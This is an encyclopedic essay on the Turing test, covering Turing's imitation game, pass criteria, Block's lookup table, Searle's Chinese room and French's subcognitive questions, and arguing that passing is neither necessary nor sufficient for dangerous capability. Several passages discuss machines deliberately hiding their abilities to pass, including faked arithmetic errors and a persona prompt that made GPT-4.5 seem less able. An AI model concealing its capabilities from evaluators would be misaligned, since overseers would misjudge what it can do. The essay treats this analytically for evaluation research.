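# The Turing test as a measure of machine intelligence, and why passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for dangerous capability

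## Turing's imitation game and the two questions asked of it

In the Turing test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human being by typed conversation alone. The British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He called it the imitation game and offered it as a substitute for the question whether machines can think. It has since become the best-known measure of artificial intelligence (AI). It is also easy to mistake for a measure of danger, by assuming that a machine that can pass for a person must be powerful enough to do serious harm, or that one that is quickly unmasked can't be much of a threat.

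Those are separate inferences, one from passing the test and one from failing it, and Turing made neither. His paper comes closest to the subject in a short reply to people who hope that machines can't think because the consequences would be dreadful. He thought their argument too weak to need refuting and suggested consoling them instead. Whether either inference holds depends on what the game measures, so this section explains the rules first.

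### The rules of the game

Turing began with a party game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, then says which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about the length of his hair, he may claim that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman gains her nothing, since the man can say the same. All answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter (a device that sends typed text down a wire), so that the interrogator can't identify the players by their voices.

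A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would now be wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman.

Some readers have concluded that the machine has to impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, thinks this unlikely. In his 2004 introduction to the paper, he notes that Turing later gives the other part to a man, and that in 1952 Turing spoke of a machine pretending to be a man. Copeland still thinks the party game has a use, which is to supply the score for the machine to match.

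Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" because he feared that defining "machine" and "think" by their ordinary use would mean settling the matter by opinion poll, which he called absurd. He dismissed the original question as too meaningless to deserve discussion. In its final form, his replacement question is whether a single digital computer, given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable programme, can play the machine's part satisfactorily against a man. One computer is enough because digital computers are universal, so any of them can mimic any other with sufficient storage and time. The question is therefore about machines that somebody could build, and the poor performance of the computers of 1950 had no bearing on it.

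The typed channel hides the players' voices and also keeps their physical abilities out of the test. Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw no more reason to penalise a machine for losing a beauty competition than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The hidden players, whom he called witnesses, may brag about their strength or heroism as much as they please, but the interrogator can't demand a practical demonstration. This restriction is sensible for a test of thinking, but it matters a good deal if the result is used as a measure of what a system can do in the world.

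### The forecast, which is not the pass mark

Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also believed that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

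Turing defined storage capacity as the logarithm to base two of the number of states a machine can be in, so the unit is the bit, and 10⁹ bits is about 125 megabytes. The computer then running at Manchester had about 165,000 bits, roughly one six-thousandth of that. He based the 10⁹ figure partly on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He inclined to the lower values and guessed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of the capacity. He expected the programming to be the hard part. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it, so he proposed looking for a quicker method, such as building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

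Turing offered the 70% and the five minutes as a prediction, though many later writers have treated them as the rule for passing. His description of the game doesn't fix a length or a score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the time allowed, the number of exchanges and the percentage of right identifications as adjustable parameters of the test, which take particular values in Turing's prediction. The test could therefore be a good one even if the prediction were badly wrong.

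That leaves the pass mark open, and *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024) lists three ways people have set it. Some use Turing's forecast, so a machine passes if interrogators pick it as the human in at least 30% of games. Others require the machine to do better than chance. A third group returns to the party game and requires interrogators to make as many mistakes with the machine as they make with a man who pretends to be a woman. A headline that a machine "passed the Turing test" therefore means little unless readers know which rule was used. For example, a program that interrogators mistake for the human in 35% of games passes by the forecast and fails by the chance standard, but it can't be judged by the third rule until someone runs the party game with comparable players and counts the errors.

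Turing's forecast was also for an easy form of the game, with an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. Proudfoot reports that in 1952 Turing predicted it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass without such restrictions.

### One witness or two

In Turing's three-party game of 1950, an interrogator questions a person and a machine and must decide which is the human. Turing also described two-party forms, in which the interrogator questions only one witness. He compared the first to a viva voce, a spoken examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. In the 1952 version, each member of a jury questions a single hidden witness, who may be a person or a machine.

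A score means different things in the two forms of the test. In a three-party test, the natural measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%, so interrogators facing a machine at that level do no better than chance. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, have since reached that level, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*. A win rate well above 50% means that interrogators can tell the two witnesses apart, since their choices are no longer random, but usually mistake the machine for the human.

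The two-party test has no built-in baseline, so a machine's score depends on how trusting the interrogators are. An interrogator who calls every witness human gives every machine 100%, however crude, and one who calls every witness a machine gives them all zero. Turing saw the second risk in his jury version, where people who dread the embarrassment of being fooled might say "machine" every time without proper thought. The three-party test removes the problem by forcing a choice, because an interrogator who finds both witnesses convincing still has to reject one. In a two-party test, the experimenter has to measure how often the same interrogators call real people human, and compare. If people score 65% and a machine 55%, the machine has fooled more than half of its interrogators but was still judged human less often than the people were.

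### Human-likeness, capability, understanding and propensity

All these scores measure how closely a witness's typed answers resemble a person's. People tend to report the result as a finding about "intelligence", but that word covers at least four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721.

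The answer shows excellent *human-likeness*, which is how closely a system's behaviour matches a person's, mistakes included. A person could plausibly take that long and make that mistake. A correct answer in a thousandth of a second would have revealed the machine, and Turing wrote elsewhere in the paper that a machine programmed to play the game would deliberately put errors into its arithmetic.

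*Capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it up and instructs it to do the task well. The exchange reveals almost nothing about capability, because a machine that can't add and one that adds perfectly but hides it could both have typed 105,621. In another sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Most people can't write a decent sonnet on request, so declining is the safer move in the game even for a machine that could write one. Similarly, if an interrogator asked how to break into a power company's computers, a machine playing well would say it didn't know, whether or not it did, because an ordinary person wouldn't know.

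Philosophers use *understanding* to mean some grasp of what the words and numbers are about, beyond producing suitable strings of them. The oldest dispute about the test is whether good answers are ever enough to establish understanding. This dispute may matter less to the study of danger than it seems to, since a program that breaks into a computer has done so whether or not it understands what a computer is.

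The last property is *propensity*, what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The machine gave the wrong sum as a witness in a game that rewards deception, so it would be rash to conclude from that answer that it would falsify a company's accounts. Nor would a polite and truthful conversation be enough to conclude that it never would.

### Danger, and what would count as a refutation

A dangerous capability is one that would let a system, or a person using it, cause severe harm. For example, a system might be able to find an undiscovered flaw in a hospital network's software and write a program that exploits it to shut the network down. This capability is dangerous even if the system never uses it unasked, because somebody may ask. If the system is also prone to take such steps on its own while pursuing another task, that propensity adds a second route to the same harm, and neither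 route requires the system to be charming or good at small talk.

The two inferences can now take an exact form. A *sufficient* condition guarantees a result, and a *necessary* condition is one without which the result cannot hold. Copeland's illustration is breathing. Anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, so spontaneous breathing is sufficient for life. It isn't necessary, because a patient can be alive without it. Applied to the Turing test, the claims are these:

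- Passing is sufficient for danger: every system that passes has a dangerous capability.
- Passing is necessary for danger: every system that has a dangerous capability passes. Put the other way round, no system that fails has one.

The second formulation of necessity, that a machine must pass the test to be dangerous, is the one with practical consequences, because it is reassuring. Someone who argues that a clumsy chatbot can't be a threat is relying on it, usually without noticing.

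The usual interpretation of Turing does not imply that passing the test is either necessary or sufficient for dangerous capability. Copeland and Proudfoot both read him as treating success in the game as sufficient for *thinking* but not necessary for it, since he allowed that a machine might think quite differently from a person. Concluding that a machine that passes is dangerous would also require the premise that anything that thinks can do severe harm, which is false of many thinking creatures.

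Any AI system falls into one of four cases:

| | Has a dangerous capability | Has no dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the Turing test** | Consistent with both claims | Refutes the claim that passing is sufficient |
| **Fails the Turing test** | Refutes the claim that passing is necessary | Consistent with both claims |

The claims that passing the Turing test is necessary for dangerous capability and that it is sufficient are both universal, so one real counterexample is enough to refute either. A harmless system that passes would refute sufficiency, and a dangerous system that fails would refute necessity. Systems that pass and are dangerous, or that fail and are harmless, are consistent with both claims, but no number of them would prove either.

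A system can be classed as passing only against a stated version of the test, with its length, interrogators and pass mark. A failure is a weak finding if nobody tried to make the system imitate a human, since a chatbot that says it is a program loses at once. The claim that a system has no dangerous capability is the hardest to justify, because a poor result in a safety test may only mean that the testers prompted or equipped the system badly. Researchers call the work of drawing out a system's full ability *elicitation*. The claim must also cover the ability to pass for human, which could itself be a means of doing harm.

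Even if both claims are refuted, passing the test could still be evidence of danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Turing meant success in the game to raise the probability that a machine is intelligent, by an amount that depends on the length and number of games and the skill of the players. Passing would similarly be evidence of danger if dangerous systems pass more often than harmless ones (P(pass | dangerous) > P(pass | harmless)), and a wider gap would make the evidence stronger. No single counterexample can settle whether they do, so researchers would need to measure human-likeness and capability in the same systems.

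## What passing the test would show: the philosophical arguments

Long before any machine could pass the test, philosophers argued about whether a machine that passes must be thinking. Several tried to settle the question by imagining a machine that would pass but plainly wouldn't think. These imagined machines also bear on whether passing is sufficient for dangerous capability.

### A machine that looks up every reply

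In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block set out to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anybody types. He imagined the enormous but finite set of all strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. A large team of programmers keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. To keep that party consistent, they might write its lines as one particular person would, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.

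The machine stores these strings on tape and does nothing but search them. Suppose the interrogator types sentence A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C, so the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It can continue for an hour because the programmers wrote a sensible reply in advance for everything the interrogator could say.

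Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and recorded it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man appears to play brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is clever. Block inferred that intelligence depends partly on the process that produces behaviour, so behaviour alone can't guarantee it.

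The idea predates Block's paper. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces it to 1956, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected that a machine with a stored reply to every possible input would pass Turing's test without thinking in any usual sense.

Such a dictionary would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰, even if it covered only an opening message of 300 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27³⁰⁰ possible messages of that length, or about 10⁴²⁹. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and the machine could give those the same reply. But Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which implies about 2³⁰⁰ plausible messages, or 10⁹⁰, still ten billion for every atom.

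Block estimated how many strings the machine would need for an hour-long test, in answer to his own objection. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences (a number he admitted was arbitrary) and the test takes a hundred of them, the machine needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He didn't think this mattered, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and even one conceivable exception would refute such a claim.

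The size of the lookup table does matter a great deal for claims about danger, because a machine too large to exist can't harm anyone.

### How long a stored conversation could last

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, grants that Block's machine is conceivable but asks how long a test it could pass in the actual universe.

The table doubles in size with every extra bit of information in the conversation, so a store of N bits can only cover tests of about log₂ N bits. Shieber estimated the largest possible N by assuming that every cube of space in the universe with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly the smallest scale at which anything could store information, holds one bit. The total is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that size could cover a test of about 670 bits. At one bit per character, that is about 140 words, which people can speak in less than a minute.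 If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would still cover only about 800 words.

The limit is tighter once the travel time of signals is included. A bigger store holds more replies, but the machine needs longer to fetch them, even at the speed of light. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated that this trade-off limits any such machine to at most about 27 seconds of conversation. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

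A smaller table, holding only a few of the possible conversations, might pass by luck. To guard against this, Shieber borrowed the interactive proof from computer science, in which a doubter puts random challenges to a claimant until chance can no longer explain the right answers. Suppose that interrogators draw *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of its doing this well would be below e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. A machine that can handle half of all possible conversations of a minute or more can't have stored them, so it must be working out its replies from something far smaller than a table. Passing would then be evidence of compact, general competence.

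The strength of that evidence depends on the interrogators, and real ones don't choose their topics at random. They ask about the weather and where the witness grew up, and a machine needs much less than general competence to handle these usual questions. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to a line of conversation that the program handles well, and the transcript impresses everyone who doesn't know this. Block pointed out that people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people might manage with a modest number of stored branches and some conversational tricks. Shieber's argument from physics rules out the complete table but not this hybrid. He also claimed only to have answered Block, and left open whether some other argument might defeat the test.

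General competence in conversation isn't a dangerous capability either, at least in one individual, since most adults have it. Aunt Bertha would presumably pass the test, and so would a machine with exactly her abilities, even though neither could break into a power station.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands what it reads. His example was the programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. If a story described a customer who got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although the story didn't mention this.

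Searle imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing back certain symbols in response to others. Unknown to him, the batches are background information about restaurants, a story and some questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are his answers. In time he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

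Searle tried the argument on AI researchers before publishing it, and he included their replies with his answers. Researchers at Berkeley said that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the batches of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A defender can say that the memorised program forms a second subsystem inside the man that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle thought this begged the question, since the only reason to believe in such a subsystem is that its answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

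Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, which would connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know that and learns no Chinese from it. Others proposed a program that simulates the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined water pipes in place of the nerve cells, with a man opening and closing the valves according to the rules, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

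The reply closest to Turing's own thinking is that people know only from behaviour that others understand anything, so they should attribute understanding to a machine that behaves equally well. Searle dismissed this in a few lines, arguing that the issue was what people attribute to each other when they attribute understanding, not how they know it is there. But elsewhere in the paper he conceded that it would be rational, and even irresistible, to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person in a wide range of situations, as long as nobody knew how it worked.

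Shieber thinks Searle's whole argument rests on faith that no system that merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent. No conversation with the room can settle the dispute, because Searle stipulated that the conversation would go perfectly.

### Harm without understanding

Block and Searle deny that their machines understand anything, but both stipulate that the machines answer questions as a person would, and that ability is enough to make them dangerous. If someone outside the Chinese room asks how to disable a city's water pumps, and the rule book is good enough to produce the answer a Chinese engineer would give, the person can follow the instructions and stop the pumps even though the man in the room doesn't understand what he has written.

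Block argued that a stored table could control a robot's actions as well as a machine's conversation, so that the robot would act as a person would in every possible situation. If the programmers modelled it on a burglar, it would burgle houses even though it had only the intelligence of a toaster. Cars also kill people, and Searle used his car, along with his adding machine, as an example of something that understands nothing.

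A less fanciful case comes from computer security, and Shieber compares it to Jones's chess games. In some systems, people prove who they are by answering challenges that only the holder of a secret key can answer. In an attack called the mafia fraud, an impostor forwards each challenge to the real key-holder, who believes he is identifying himself to somebody else, and then sends back the answers. The impostor gains access without knowing the key, even though his answers are, in Block's terms, mere echoes.

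Understanding might still matter in practice if systems without it break down in unfamiliar situations. This is a claim about capability, which testers can check by looking for breakdowns, without settling what understanding is. The thought experiments can't support the claim, since both philosophers assumed that their machines never break down.

These arguments also don't show that a machine that passes is dangerous. A table of Aunt Bertha's replies and a table of a poisoner's would work the same way, with equally little understanding. They would differ in the replies the programmers had recorded, and an hour of small talk might not reveal the difference.

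### Interrogators who are easy to fool

Other critics question what the performance itself shows. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson mocked the imitation game with a toe-stepping game, in which an interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to judge whether a man or a woman is stepping on it. A box that drops a rock on the foot could replace one player and do just as well, but nobody would credit it with any other human ability. According to Shieber, Gunderson thought such tests miss flexibility of behaviour. The imitation game is much broader than toe-stepping because the interrogator may ask about anything, but it tests flexibility only if the interrogator uses that freedom.

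Some interrogators are easily impressed. Block pointed to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist and was good at fooling people in short conversations. He thought it silly to decide whether a machine thinks by how gullible its interrogators are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that charming unsuspecting users isn't the same as passing. In Turing's game the interrogator knows that one of the witnesses is a machine, and the machine has to withstand that suspicion over many trials. This answers the objection based on ELIZA, but a suspicious interrogator may still not know what to ask.

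*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), by the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Ken Ford, criticises the test's design as an experiment. Graduate students in psychology learn never to design an experiment to find no difference, because nobody can say how hard the experimenter should have looked. The imitation game does this, since the machine passes when the interrogator fails to tell it from a human. A pass could therefore mean that the machine is intelligent or that the interrogator didn't ask sufficiently revealing questions. To rule out the second explanation, the organisers would have to know which questions are revealing, a problem the test was meant to avoid. Hayes and Ford also noticed that interrogators in later contests immediately spotted some programs by their resemblance to ELIZA, so a program that passes in one decade might fail in the next.

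Hayes and Ford also objected that the game rewards deception. To win, a machine must not only fake slips in arithmetic, as Turing expected, but also keep track of the impression it is making and lie when necessary. One contest winner deliberately mistyped words, then backspaced to correct them at human typing speed. They concluded that the test would produce "an artificial con artist". A skilled con artist can certainly do harm, but a machine could have this narrow skill without knowing any chemistry or being able to write working code.

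### A pass as evidence

The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that passing the test should count as evidence of intelligence rather than proof. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), he defends it as an inductive test and rejects the common view that it defines intelligence. In a passage quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he holds that success in a rigorous test would be good enough evidence to infer that a machine is intelligent. People could withdraw that inference later if they learnt, for example, that the machine used a lookup table.

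Shieber describes this as reasoning to the best explanation, so the argument is only as strong as its comparison with rival explanations. In 1978 Douglas Stalker replied to Moor that a better explanation is that the machine is merely following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explains the result at least as well. The rival explanations are stronger when passing is taken as evidence of dangerous capability. A machine may pass because it has learnt from a great deal of human conversation, because somebody gave it a good character to play, or because its interrogators questioned it poorly, and none of these requires a dangerous capability.

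Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a pass is worth. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 10% of AI systems have a dangerous capability, that 80% of the dangerous ones pass the Turing test, and that 60% of the others pass too. Out of 1,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
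| **Not dangerous** | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| **Total** | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Of the 620 systems that pass, 80 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 13%. Of the 380 that fail, 20 are dangerous, so a failure lowers it to about 5%. Both results are evidence, but neither would justify a decision on its own. Someone who treated a pass as proof of danger would be wrong about 540 of the 620 systems that passed, and someone who treated a failure as proof of safety would release 20 dangerous systems.

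The value of a pass depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, here 80/60 or about 1.3. If every system passed, the ratio would be 1 and the result would be worthless. A pass distinguishes less between systems as more of them pass, which is a practical concern now that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 have passed short versions of the test.

### Would a harder test do better?

A harder test could raise that ratio. Suppose, again for illustration, that 40% of dangerous systems and only 5% of the others pass a harder test. A pass would then raise the probability of danger from 10% to about 47%. A failure would lower it only to about 6.6%, which is less reassuring than a failure on the easier test, because most dangerous systems now fail too.

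Making the test harder doesn't by itself make a pass stronger evidence that a system is dangerous. If a harder test halves both pass rates, to 40% for dangerous systems and 30% for harmless ones, the ratio stays the same and a pass still raises the probability of danger from 10% to 13%. The added difficulty has to come from tasks that dangerous systems can do and harmless ones can't. Proposals for a harder test differ a good deal on this point.

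The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Turing's test was hard enough, provided that the interrogator could ask about anything and asked searching questions. "I defy anyone to improve upon it," he wrote in 1985. He assumed that nothing could win an unrestricted game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clever things, so a few well-chosen questions would reveal a great deal. He knew that such shortcuts can go wrong, and illustrated this with a test for great cities. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. The test works well on cities that aren't trying to pass it, but a small town could pass by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. Similarly, the better a developer tunes a system to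 win the imitation game, the less a win reveals about what else the system can do.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a broader test, the Total Turing Test (T3), in which a robot would have to match people in seeing, handling objects and moving around as well as in conversation. He returned to it in *Language Evolution and Direct vs Indirect Symbol Grounding*, a published conversation with ChatGPT about how words get their meaning. A robot that passed would have physical abilities that no typed test can reveal, and some of them could be used to hurt people. But a system that came nowhere near passing could still be very dangerous, because cyberattacks don't require a body.

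Other proposals make the conversation longer. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. In two hours, judges have far more opportunity than in five minutes to follow up an answer, return to an earlier topic or teach the witness something new and see whether it has learnt it. Stock replies and a charming manner would probably not fool a judge for that long, so this test does much to answer the objection about gullible judges.

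The forecasting site Metaculus used a similar test in its question about when developers will announce the first general AI system. In the two-hour test, judges were told to ask difficult questions and try to identify the machine, and participants could exchange images and audio as well as text. Metaculus also required the same system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions across many academic subjects and solve programming problems at the level of a job interview. These additional tasks measure performance directly, and the programming problems come closer to a dangerous capability than conversation does.

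A machine that passed the two-hour tests would have shown roughly the competence of an ordinary person at a keyboard. That could be serious in itself, since an operator can run thousands of copies of a program at once. The danger would then depend on the number of copies, their speed and the tools they had, none of which the judges examine. The tests also can't reliably measure abilities beyond an ordinary person's, because a machine does best to hide them, even in a long interview. Organisers could test for greater expertise by recruiting virologists as both the judges and the human witnesses, but the judges would learn more about the machine's knowledge of virology by telling it to stop imitating a person and answer as well as it can.

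## What failing the test would show: the philosophical arguments

Turing noticed early in his 1950 paper that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he can't think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do, and lose the game as a result. Turing called this objection "a very strong one".

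Turing considered the objection that a machine might think in a way very different from a human and fail the game for that reason. He replied that if somebody nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game well, the objection needn't trouble anyone. This reply covers machines that pass but not machines that fail, so he claims that passing is sufficient for thinking, not that it is necessary. A machine that fails may not be thinking at all, or it may be thinking in a way that doesn't look human, and the result of the game doesn't show which.

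Turing conceded that a machine could think and still fail the test. A machine that doesn't think could also do serious harm, since the machines in Block's and Searle's thought experiments could answer a saboteur's questions without understanding them. We therefore can't argue that a machine that fails the test doesn't think, and so can't do serious harm.

### Losing by being too good

In Turing's sample exchange, the witness adds 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. The tens column comes to 12, and anyone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 16 in the hundreds column instead of 17. Turing didn't explain the mistake, but it is a very human one, and a wrong digit chosen at random would usually be less convincing.

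Turing wrote that the machine would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise unmask it. A mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake.

Probability theory gives the exact amount that a difference in skill reveals. Take a two-party test in which the witness is equally likely to be a person or a machine. Any rule for judging comes down to a set *A* of answers that make the judge say "machine", while every other answer makes the judge say "person". Let M(*A*) be the probability that the machine's answer falls in *A*, and P(*A*) the probability that a person's does. The judge is right about the machine with probability M(*A*) and right about the person with probability 1 − P(*A*), so the judge's overall accuracy is:

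½ M(*A*) + ½ (1 − P(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (M(*A*) − P(*A*))

The best possible judge chooses the set *A* that maximizes M(*A*) − P(*A*). This maximum is the total variation distance (TV), and the judge is right with probability ½ + TV/2. TV ranges from 0, when the machine gives each answer as often as the person does and the judge can only guess, to 1, when the two never give the same answer and the judge is always right.

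Now suppose the judge sets one hard sum, which the machine gets right 99% of the time and people get right 60% of the time. A judge who looks only at whether the answer is correct does best by saying "machine" when it is and "human" when it isn't. TV is then 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39, and the judge's accuracy is 69.5%. One question therefore takes the judge almost to the 70% in Turing's forecast, which was for five minutes of questioning. (The forecast was also for the three-party game, but the judge's accuracy is the same there if the interrogator gives both witnesses the sum, picks whichever one got it right as the machine, and guesses when both or neither did.) With five independent sums of this kind, the best judge's accuracy rises to about 94%.

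A machine that is worse than people is just as easy to detect. If it gets the hard sum right only 21% of the time, the gap is again 0.39, and the judge does equally well by saying "machine" when the answer is wrong. The same arithmetic applies to any task, as these invented figures show:

| Task | People succeed | Machine succeeds | TV | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sum, weak machine | 60% | 21% | 0.39 | 69.5% |
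| Hard sum, strong machine | 60% | 99% | 0.39 | 69.5% |
| Finding a security flaw in a program | 1% | 40% | 0.39 | 69.5% |

Judges identify all three as machines equally often, although the first is merely bad at arithmetic and the third could be very dangerous. Failing the test therefore shows that a machine differs from people, but not whether it is better or worse than they are, which someone needs to know to judge whether it is dangerous.

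The strong machine, which would normally get 99 of every 100 sums right, can match people by deliberately getting about 39 of those 99 wrong, provided that it also copies people's typical mistakes and speed. The weak machine can't choose to be right more often. A system that is too good to pass can therefore pass if somebody instructs it to hold back, as researchers later did with GPT-4.5 by giving it a persona prompt (instructions to play a particular human character) that made it seem less able. Someone who wants a system to find security flaws has no reason to give it such instructions, so the more useful configuration is also more likely to fail the test.

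The formula describes an ideal judge, and a real one may never think to ask an arithmetic question. But a single revealing answer can be enough to expose the machine. Hayes and Ford complained that the game can detect only complete success, since a man who failed to seem feminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose the party game. A machine that resembles people in nine answers out of ten would also fail, and the verdict would not show how close it came or what was in the tenth answer.

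### Questions that draw on a human life

Programmers can disguise a machine's arithmetic because they know roughly how people do sums. The cognitive scientist Robert French (1990) argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that they couldn't disguise everything. He agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but disagreed about whether anybody could build one, because he thought only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

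His argument rests on what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". An interrogator could measure these reaction times in a sample of people the day before the test, set both witnesses the same task, and pick as the human the one whose times are closer to the sample's average. To fake the results, programmers would need to know how strongly people associate every pair of concepts. They would even have to link the steps of baking a cake in the order people normally follow.

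A critic might call this unfair, since reaction times have little to do with intelligence. French therefore offered questions that look ordinary. He would ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, and how good "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people would find the cereal name awful, the teddy bear's rather sweet and the film star's hopeless, though they might struggle to explain why. "Flugly" suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", and to a child even "ugly" recalls the Ugly Duckling.

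Other questions use only familiar words, asking, for example, how good pens are as weapons or dry leaves are as hiding places. No dictionary mentions that children hide in piles of leaves, but French guessed that people might rate dry leaves a 4. The interrogator would first ask a sample of people fifty to a hundred such questions, then compare the witnesses' ratings with theirs. Each rating might separate a machine from a person only slightly, but the differences would add up.

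French didn't think the organisers could solve the problem by banning these questions, because a test of intelligence has to examine how a witness sorts things into categories and draws analogies, and those abilities depend on the same associations. He imagined a being exactly like a person except that its eyes were on its knees. It would experience cycling, crowded corridors and long trousers so differently that its associations would eventually give it away, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes has anything to do with intelligence.

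In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), Peter Turney, a computer scientist at Canada's National Research Council, tried French's questions on a program with no body. He used the AltaVista search engine to count how often words appeared near each other on about 350 million web pages. For the "Flugly" questions, he counted how often a word beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" or "bear" on pages with a suitable context, then converted the frequencies into ratings by a rule he had fixed in advance. As a name, "Flugly" scored 1 for the actress, 2 for an accountant in a comic film and 10 for the teddy bear, the same order French had given. Rated as musical instruments, banana peels scored 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10.

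This is thin evidence, because Turney asked only eleven questions and checked the answers by an informal survey. The program rated the smells of a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor at 5, its default, because the searches found nothing useful. Its only match for the actress came from a milk advertising campaign, where "Flu" was the start of "Fluid". But the experiment makes it plausible that people's writing contains enough of their associations for a machine to use them without having had the experiences.

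Language models learn from far more text, and some have since passed short versions of the test. French's claim that a machine without human experience would always fail now looks doubtful, though a short game doesn't settle it unless the interrogators have prepared questions as carefully as he proposed. If he was right, failing the test would not help show whether a machine is dangerous, because every machine would fail, dangerous or harmless.

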